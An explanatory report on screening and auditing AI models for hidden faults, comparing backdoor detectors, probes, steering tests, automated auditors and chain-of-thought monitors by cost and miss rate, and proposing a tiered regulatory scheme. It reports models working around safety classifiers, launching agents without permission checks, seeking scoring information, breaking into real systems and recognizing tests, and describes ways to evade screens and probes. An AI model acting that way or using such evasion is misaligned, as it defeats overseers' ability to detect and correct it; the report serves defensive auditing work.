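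The best version of the weight comparison, which used the J++ lens, ranked a word describing the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Fitting the simpler J-lens on Llama-3.3 70B with the team's settings would cost about $84, and an auditor could reuse that lens for every model fine-tuned from the same base. But the researchers already knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to recognize it in lists that include words unrelated to a backdoor. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, the trigger ranked just as high in those models.

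*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour. The method trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its response to the trigger, so prompts on which their activations still differ widely deserve attention. For a model the size of Llama-3.3 70B, one pass of this training costs about $5 if the prompts average 500 tokens.

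The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, it scored 0.40 to 0.85 on eight models with backdoors, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. The researchers had included a few groups because they were close to a trigger. An auditor who didn't know what to expect would need a much larger collection of prompts, and might still have none close enough to the trigger.

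### Varying a concept inside the model

Sensitivity tests with steering vectors measure how much a model's decisions depend on something that should be irrelevant, such as gender. A steering vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) remove any explicit mention of the concept from the prompt. They then move the activation at one layer to a neutral point and add the vector at 11 strengths, which for gender range from strongly masculine to strongly feminine. The slope of the model's answers across these strengths measures its sensitivity.

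The usual test, which changes the wording of the prompt, found smaller effects than steering did. When Llama-3.1 8B judged loan applicants, changing the stated gender altered its predictions of bad credit by less than one percentage point, while steering showed a gap of about five. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, decided whether to recommend convicting defendants based on a short statement. Switching the statement between two American dialects changed its conviction rate by about 3 points, while steering from "white" to "black" raised it by about 20.

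For 1,000 loan applications of 500 tokens each, the test would cost about $1.50 on Llama-3.3 70B. Finding the steering vector costs extra, but the same vector can be used for many tasks.

The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Saul-7B's 20-point result fell to under 5 points when the steering vector came from a different dataset. The prompt tests were even less reliable, since stating the defendant's race outright gave a gap of about 15 points in the opposite direction. Cyberey and colleagues also found that prompts with stronger indirect hints about gender gave results closer to those from steering, which suggests that steering finds real bias. But steering can create combinations of activations that no real application would produce, so an auditor should look for actual prompts that show the same bias before reporting it. This method has no detection rate because nobody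 knew how biased the models were.

### Two behavioural screens for comparison

An auditor can also have another model do the questioning. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool, an auditor model receives a short instruction, invents a scenario and plays the user and the environment. A judge model then scores the conversation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) allows the auditor model 30 turns per conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues ran about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns on each model and passed along the 50 most worrying. If the auditor and judge models together use 50,000 tokens per conversation, at an assumed $2 per million, those 318 conversations cost about $32 per model.

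An automated auditor's results depend heavily on how researchers set up the questioning. In *ANCHOR* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 for harm and risk under Petri and 82.1 under a rival tool that lets the model take real actions on a computer. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare versions of a model trained on differently filtered data. One kind of filtering looked slightly better than none after 30 turns and slightly worse after 10. Giving the auditor model more information doesn't necessarily help. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that giving it a codebase sometimes reduced how much bad behaviour it drew out, and found no convincing benefit from showing it the target's earlier transcripts. A clean result from one automated auditor is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

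The other behavioural screen is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Using a 70-billion-parameter model as the reader costs the same $530 per million transcripts of 2,000 tokens. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for this to work. Two of these are that the model must need written reasoning for complex tasks and that the monitor must catch the harm when it appears in that reasoning. This screen is becoming less informative, as Lindsey reported of recent Claude models.

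### What can defeat a screen

Probes most often fail on flaws that look different from their training examples. In Goyal, Cen and Ho's experiments, the probes often missed unfamiliar lies. Google's best short-trained probes likewise missed many attacks that a model had rewritten. More varied training data seems to help. FAR.AI's probes were still improving when the researchers ran out of examples.

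Cheap checks can also miss a problem when the model recognizes the test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) points out that an auditor model has to invent an entire environment, and inconsistencies in it can reveal the test. Its audits therefore start from a transcript of real work, which the auditor continues. Probes on real users' conversations avoid the problem because nothing is staged, but they can find only behaviour that has already occurred in use.

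People who train a model can also hide a flaw from a particular screen. When Petrowitsch and colleagues penalized their models for using a backdoor's words on ordinary prompts, the activation and output comparisons no longer detected the backdoor, while the weight comparison was mostly unaffected. Reordering the units inside a layer, which doesn't change the model's behaviour, made the weight comparison fail and left the other two mostly unaffected. No method worked against both tricks, so an auditor should run at least two. Probes are vulnerable too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* describes a model that learned, with very little fine-tuning, to change its own activations along the direction a monitor was reading.

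A developer can also change what the auditor sees without touching the model. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, study an auditor who checks whether a classifier gives favourable answers to two groups at similar rates. If the developer knows which queries count, the number of answers it must change is at least

(|gap| − tolerance) × size of the smaller group.

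With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a developer must change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers to hide one percentage point of bias. If the auditor already knows the correct answers to five of the queries, and the developer fails to distinguish these from the rest 80% of the time, the auditor has only about a 2% chance of catching the change.

Their remedy is to hide which queries the auditor will check. The developer first commits to answers for a much larger set. The auditor then retrieves a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching records without revealing which ones. To pass reliably, the developer has to falsify answers across the whole set. In experiments with twice as many answers as the auditor sampled, hiding half the bias took about four times as many changes, and the chance of detection roughly doubled. With 50 known answers, the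 chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% in the easiest case, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% in the hardest, where one group was very small.

The protocol adds little overhead. Each retrieval takes about a millisecond to a few seconds, depending on the size of the set, though the developer also has to run the model on the extra queries. The protocol covers only a classifier's answers. A developer could in principle commit to recorded activations in the same way, but the auditor would still need some activations known to be genuine, which probably means running the true model at least briefly.

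### Costs and misses side by side

The compute estimates below are for a model the size of Llama-3.3 70B and use the assumptions given above. The detection rates come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Screen | Computing cost | Detection and false alarms | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | Almost nothing with existing activations, otherwise $530 per million transcripts | 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false alarms; 57% of falsified agent records at 2% | Long texts, unfamiliar lies, misleading words, model updates |
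| Probe with an inserted question | About 2% more than running the model | 94% of one model's denials of a hidden goal at 2% false alarms | 2% when the same model spoke to a free user |
| Activation comparison | About $11 per pair of versions, plus agent fees | Broad aim found for 91% of 33 narrowly trained models; no overall false-alarm rate | Varied training data, penalties on ordinary prompts |
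| Weight comparison | About $84 per base model | Relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 backdoor tests; no overall false-alarm rate | Reordered units, harmless training on the same prompts |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | About $5 per training pass | Ranks prompts, with scores of 0.40 to 0.85 out of 1 | No test prompt close to the trigger |
| Steering sensitivity test | About $1.50 per 1,000 inputs | Found gaps of 5 and 20 points where prompt tests found under 1 and about 3; true bias unknown | Size of the result depends on the vector |
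| Automated questioning | About $32 per model | One of three saboteurs flagged without human help in Anthropic's test | Contrived scenarios, too few turns, choice of auditor |
| Reading written reasoning | $530 per million transcripts | No single rate, as it depends on how much the model writes down | Reasoning that the model leaves unwritten |

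## How should screening decide where the expensive checks go?

A screen saves money only if it sends on few enough cases. For n transcripts, two-stage testing costs

n·s + n·[π·R + (1 − π)·F]·c,

where s is the price of screening one transcript, c the price of a full check, R the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. π is the base rate, the share of transcripts that are really bad. The square brackets hold the share that the screen flags, which is the bad transcripts it catches plus the good ones it flags by mistake.

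*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) applies the bracketed formula to a camera that inspects cloth. About 8% of the images showed a defect. The first stage flagged all of these but also 49% of the good images, so it forwarded 53% of images to the second stage, and 85% of those were false alarms. The two-stage design saved about 5% of the computing, compared with a projected 45% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

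### A worked example

When bad transcripts are very rare, most of the transcripts a screen flags can be good ones. Suppose an auditor has 10 million transcripts and 100 of them are bad, a base rate of 0.001%. A screen with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 90 bad transcripts and about 100,000 good ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. If the base rate were 5%, 83% of the same screen's flags would be correct.

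Assume that a full check costs $100, which pays for an hour of a person's time or roughly one attribution graph for a 2,000-token transcript. Checking everything the screen flags then costs about $10 million, while running a model the size of Llama-3.3 70B over all the transcripts costs $5,300. A budget of $100,000 pays for 1,000 full checks. If 90 of them go to bad transcripts, 910 are left for false alarms among the 9,999,900 good transcripts, so the screen's false-positive rate can be at most about 0.009%.

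The lowest false-alarm rate that Kramár and colleagues measured on short ordinary prompts was 0.1%, for a probe designed with AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system. The probe caught about 90% of short attacks, matching the detection rate in the example. But it would still raise 10,000 false alarms, which would cost $1 million to check.

Some real monitors send very few cases to people. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 of them, at most about 0.01%, triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. In a review described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one in 111,000. Sonnet was looking for one narrow kind of content, which probably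 helped keep the rate low.

A low alert rate doesn't show how many bad cases the monitor missed. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is reassuring, but employees can report only what they notice.

The base rate in the example is plausible for some behaviours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable worked around safety classifiers in less than 0.01% of monitored completions and tried to launch other agents without permission checks in less than 0.001%. These figures come from Anthropic's own monitoring, so they exclude anything it missed.

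### Adding a second screen

A second, middle-priced screen can reduce the cost. Suppose a strong language model reads each flagged transcript for 10 cents, enough for 50,000 tokens at the $2 per million assumed earlier. If, like the first screen, it has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the two screens' errors are independent, the rates multiply. Together the screens catch 81% of the bad transcripts and raise false alarms on 0.01% of the good ones.

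| Design | Full checks | Bad transcripts found | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 10 million | 100 | $1 billion |
| One screen, check all flags | 100,089 | 90 | $10 million |
| One screen, check 1,000 flags at random | 1,000 | About 1 | $105,000 |
| One screen with 0.1% false alarms | 10,090 | 90 | $1 million |
| Two independent screens | 1,081 | 81 | $123,000 |
| Two screens, but the second has 14% false alarms on flagged cases | 14,171 | 81 | $1.4 million |

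(The table assumes that a full check always recognizes a bad transcript.)

To meet the $100,000 budget exactly, the second screen would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% on the transcripts it reads. That is a much easier target than 0.009%, but only if the two screens' errors are independent. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that they often aren't, because two differently prompted models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs.

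In the last row of the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false-alarm rate of 0.3% on the ordinary prompts that Kramár and colleagues used, but 14% on harmless questions that resembled attacks. The harmless transcripts that a first screen flags are likely to resemble attacks too. An auditor should therefore test the second screen on transcripts the first has already flagged, since its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic will be too low an estimate.

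The two screens should also rely on different evidence, such as activations for one and the model's actions for the other. Anthropic found that its new reasoning-based monitors would have missed the most worrying of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation.

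A case that the first screen drops never reaches the second. Two recent studies in other fields illustrate this. *Escalate or Close* (2026) put low-compute first stages in front of a model that detects attacks on websites, and each forwarded the top 20% of traffic. For one type of attack missing from the training data, the main model escalated 99% of cases on its own, 79% with a small language model in front, and 19% with a simple text-pattern model in front. *WebOverlay* (2026) tried to halve the number of web pages its main model examined for pop-ups, and missed about a third of the true cases. It recommends running the main model on every page when misses matter.

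These results favour a loose first screen, but loosening it raises the cost of later stages. If the first screen's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%, the extra reading costs $20,000 and the extra full checks cost $200,000, unless the auditor also tightens the second screen. *CascadeFilter* (2026) therefore searches for both thresholds together and takes the cheapest pair that meets a target accuracy. An auditor could do the same with a target detection rate, if there were enough known bad cases to measure it.

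### Checking groups instead of transcripts

Many false alarms have the same cause, so people don't always have to examine them one at a time. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic first screened transcripts using SAE latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with an ordinary explanation, such as the model reading a text about deception. People reviewed only the most concerning groups.

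In one of the flagged episodes, the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored. Anthropic presents such episodes as case studies, so we can't tell from them how many bad episodes the process missed.

In the worked example, if the 100,000 flags were sorted into 200 groups, having a person spend an hour on each group would cost $20,000, plus the cost of the sorting. However, a single genuine case can be missed if it ends up in a large group of harmless ones. Checking a few random transcripts from every discarded group would reduce that risk a little.

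### Choosing where to look

The choice of transcripts can matter more than the quality of the screen. When faults are rare, the cost of finding one bad transcript is roughly

c·F ÷ (π·R).

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a search of 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs found six, or one in 23,500, in which Claude broke into real systems. With the screen and prices in the example, finding each one would cost about $26,000. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider set contained seven known bad runs, or one in 69 million. At that rate, finding each one would cost about $76 million.

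The narrow search was thousands of times more efficient, but it missed the seventh run because the AI agent Anthropic had used to find evaluations with possible internet access overlooked a set of them. Even a perfect screen can't flag a transcript it isn't given. A sensible plan is to spend most of the money where faults seem likely and run at least one cheap screen over everything else.

An auditor must also choose which versions of a model to examine. A new base model deserves the most attention because the old dictionaries won't fit it. A light update may need only a comparison with the previous version. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of its agents. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored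 use, and nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions.

Screening could also start with training environments, the tasks a model practises on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company sorts them by risk and keeps some high-risk ones paused until people have reviewed them. Auditors could use the same ranking to decide which training transcripts to read.

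Screening for each additional behaviour adds false alarms. If an auditor screens for 50 unrelated behaviours and each screen flags 1% of good transcripts, together they flag about 39% of them. The expensive checks should therefore go first to harmful behaviours that ordinary testing is unlikely to expose, such as deliberate underperformance.

Training dictionaries for four of Kimi K2's layers instead of all 61 would cut only about $29,000 from a $520,000 audit. Choosing layers saves more with natural language autoencoders, which would cost about $328,000 for all 80 layers of Llama-3.3 70B and $16,000 for four. An auditor could train cheap probes at every layer and buy the expensive tools only for the layers where the probes perform best. However, the best layer for detecting a known kind of lie may be a poor one for detecting an unknown kind.

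### How much of the network needs explaining?

An audit for one fault may not require an explanation of the whole network. If the parts involved in deception made up a millionth of Kimi K2's trillion parameters, the auditor would have to understand about a million parameters. A full explanation could be about as long as the model, which would be as much text as a million novels at one byte per parameter. Using familiar concepts might make it a hundred times shorter, and AI models could write and search it, but no audit team could read it all.

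Nobody knows in advance which millionth of the model to explain. An auditor can find the parts that are active during known examples of deception, but the model may deceive in other ways that use other parts. Each part may also have several roles. In Claude Mythos Preview, moderately amplifying a latent for unsafe code made the model refuse a risky search for passwords and other credentials, rather than search harder as one might expect.

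The two positions are easier to reconcile if we treat finding a fault and ruling one out as separate tasks. A partial explanation can confirm a particular fault, especially if changing the relevant activation changes the behaviour, but it can't show that the rest of the network is free of faults. Explaining somewhat more of the network wouldn't help much, since an auditor who understood 10% of the parameters could say little about the other 90%. An auditor can draw conclusions about cases that no tool has flagged only by sampling some of them.

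### Random checks

If an auditor fully checks n randomly chosen, unflagged transcripts and finds no faults, the fault rate among all unflagged transcripts is probably below 3/n. If the rate were p, the chance of finding no faults would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 checks with no faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged transcripts have faults.

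This is weak assurance for rare faults. In the worked example, 1% of the unflagged transcripts would be 99,000, but the screen missed only ten. Showing that no more than ten remained would take about 3 million full checks and cost nearly $300 million. Anthropic's system card mentions internal discussion of behaviours too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations.

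The auditor can tighten the upper bound on the fault rate by using the middle-priced screen on the random sample. Screening 30,000 unflagged transcripts costs $3,000, and checking 300 false alarms costs another $30,000. If the checks find no faults and the screen would have caught 90% of them, the upper bound is 3 ÷ (0.9 × 30,000), or about 0.011%. That is 90 times tighter than the bound from 300 direct checks and costs only $3,000 more, but it covers only faults the screen can recognize.

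The auditor can measure the detection rate with less compute by planting 100 transcripts with known faults in the collection and counting how many the screen flags. If it flags them all, it probably misses fewer than 3% of cases like those, but natural faults may look different. The auditor also needs to measure the false-alarm rate. To show that this rate is below 0.009%, the screen has to process about 33,000 harmless transcripts without flagging any.

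Random checks also make a screen harder to evade. A developer who knows the rule could train a model until its scores fall just below the threshold, but any unflagged case might still get a full check. The deterrent is small for individual transcripts but much larger for whole models. If one in five unflagged versions gets a full audit, a developer who hides flaws in three such versions has about a 49% chance that the auditor examines at least one of them.

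### What tax authorities have learned

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has combined risk-based and random audits for decades. Most of its audits are cheap. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* reports that the IRS closed about 626,000 audits of individual tax returns in fiscal year 2022. The IRS conducted 85% of them by mail, and these usually covered only a few items. The rest were more thorough field audits.

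*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS chooses whom to audit. The agency uses a risk score to help pick returns that are likely to need a large correction. It also selects about 15,000 returns a year at random and examines them almost line by line. It uses these random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall and to train the risk score. It doesn't train the score on the risk-selected audits.

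Henderson and colleagues used IRS data from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted correction brought in a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment. Adding a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. To remove it entirely, they gave every return a known chance of selection, with higher chances for riskier returns, and weighted each result by one over that chance. A return with a one-in-a-hundred chance of selection therefore stands for a hundred returns. These estimates varied more from sample to sample, but the revenue was comparable to the other methods'.

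This method would suit AI audits well. The auditor would give transcripts just below the threshold a higher chance of selection than those far below it. The random checks would then find more faults, and the auditor could still estimate what the screen missed.

The IRS has also let its screening information go out of date. *Tax Administration*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the IRS had made no detailed study of compliance since the late 1980s. The IRS then reviewed about 47,000 random returns for the 2001 tax year. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* found that some risk scores in another IRS program hadn't been updated since 2001. AI models change much faster than taxpayers, so an old screen is probably worse than an old tax score.

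Even the random draw needs oversight. *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general for the tax agency, found that staff had not selected seed numbers independently before one stage of sampling. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random draw, and anyone who knows the seed and the program can predict which cases the computer will pick. In an AI audit, the regulator could draw the seed after the developer has handed over a fixed list of transcripts and model versions.

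The comparison with tax audits has limits. Underpaid tax is common enough for 15,000 random audits to measure it, but if 15,000 AI checks found no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as 0.02%, or about 2,000 of the transcripts in the example. Critics of random tax audits complain about the burden on honest taxpayers. Checking a harmless transcript imposes little comparable burden, unless it contains a real user's conversation.

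### A scheme a regulator could write down

No regulator has adopted the tiers below. They are a synthesis of the evidence so far, and the numbers in them are starting points.

| Tier | When it applies | What the auditor does | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | Every version that staff or customers use as an agent, before wide use and again after a month of use | Two screens based on different evidence, 100 planted cases, false alarms measured again on harmless transcripts | $20,000 |
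| 2. Targeted check | When a trigger below occurs | 1,000 full checks, at least 300 of them on random unflagged transcripts, with internal tools at a few layers | $100,000 |
| 3. Full audit | Every new base model, one in five other versions at random, and any version in which a targeted check confirms concealment | Dictionaries for every layer, tests of causes and a wide set of behaviours | $520,000, or $394,000 with reused dictionaries |

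A version would move from the first tier to the second if any of these happened:

- The auditor confirms one case that could have caused serious harm.
- Both screens flag the same behaviour more often than in the previous version.
- A screen catches fewer than 80 of the 100 planted cases.
- The model shows signs of suspecting a test, in its text or its activations, in more than 5% of behavioural tests.
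- The developer refuses access that the auditor has requested in writing.

The fourth trigger covers a case where clean behavioural results are weak evidence. The last trigger removes an incentive to withhold access, since refusing would lead to a longer examination.

A developer with two new base models and ten lighter updates a year would spend $240,000 screening all twelve versions, $1.04 million fully auditing the two base models, and $788,000 fully auditing two randomly chosen updates. If three other updates trigger targeted checks, the year's total is about $2.4 million, compared with about $5 million for fully auditing all twelve versions.

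The scheme's weakest assumption is that a full check gives the right answer. In the auditing experiments described earlier, internal tools often added little, and agents sometimes ignored good evidence. If a $100 check detects only half of the bad transcripts it examines, the auditor finds half as many, and the upper bound on the rate of bad transcripts from a clean random sample doubles.

The scheme also depends on complete records. The Next Web reported that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking of harmful content and the logging of flagged traffic in the contractor chats that Anthropic later reviewed. An auditor sampling at random from the logs would have missed the conversations that mattered. A regulator would therefore need a separate rule on what developers must log, and a way to compare the logs with the chips' actual use.

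The cut-offs of 80 planted cases, 5% of tests and one version in five are judgments that aren't based on data. A regulator could revise them after a year or two of random audits, provided no one cuts those audits to save money before then.
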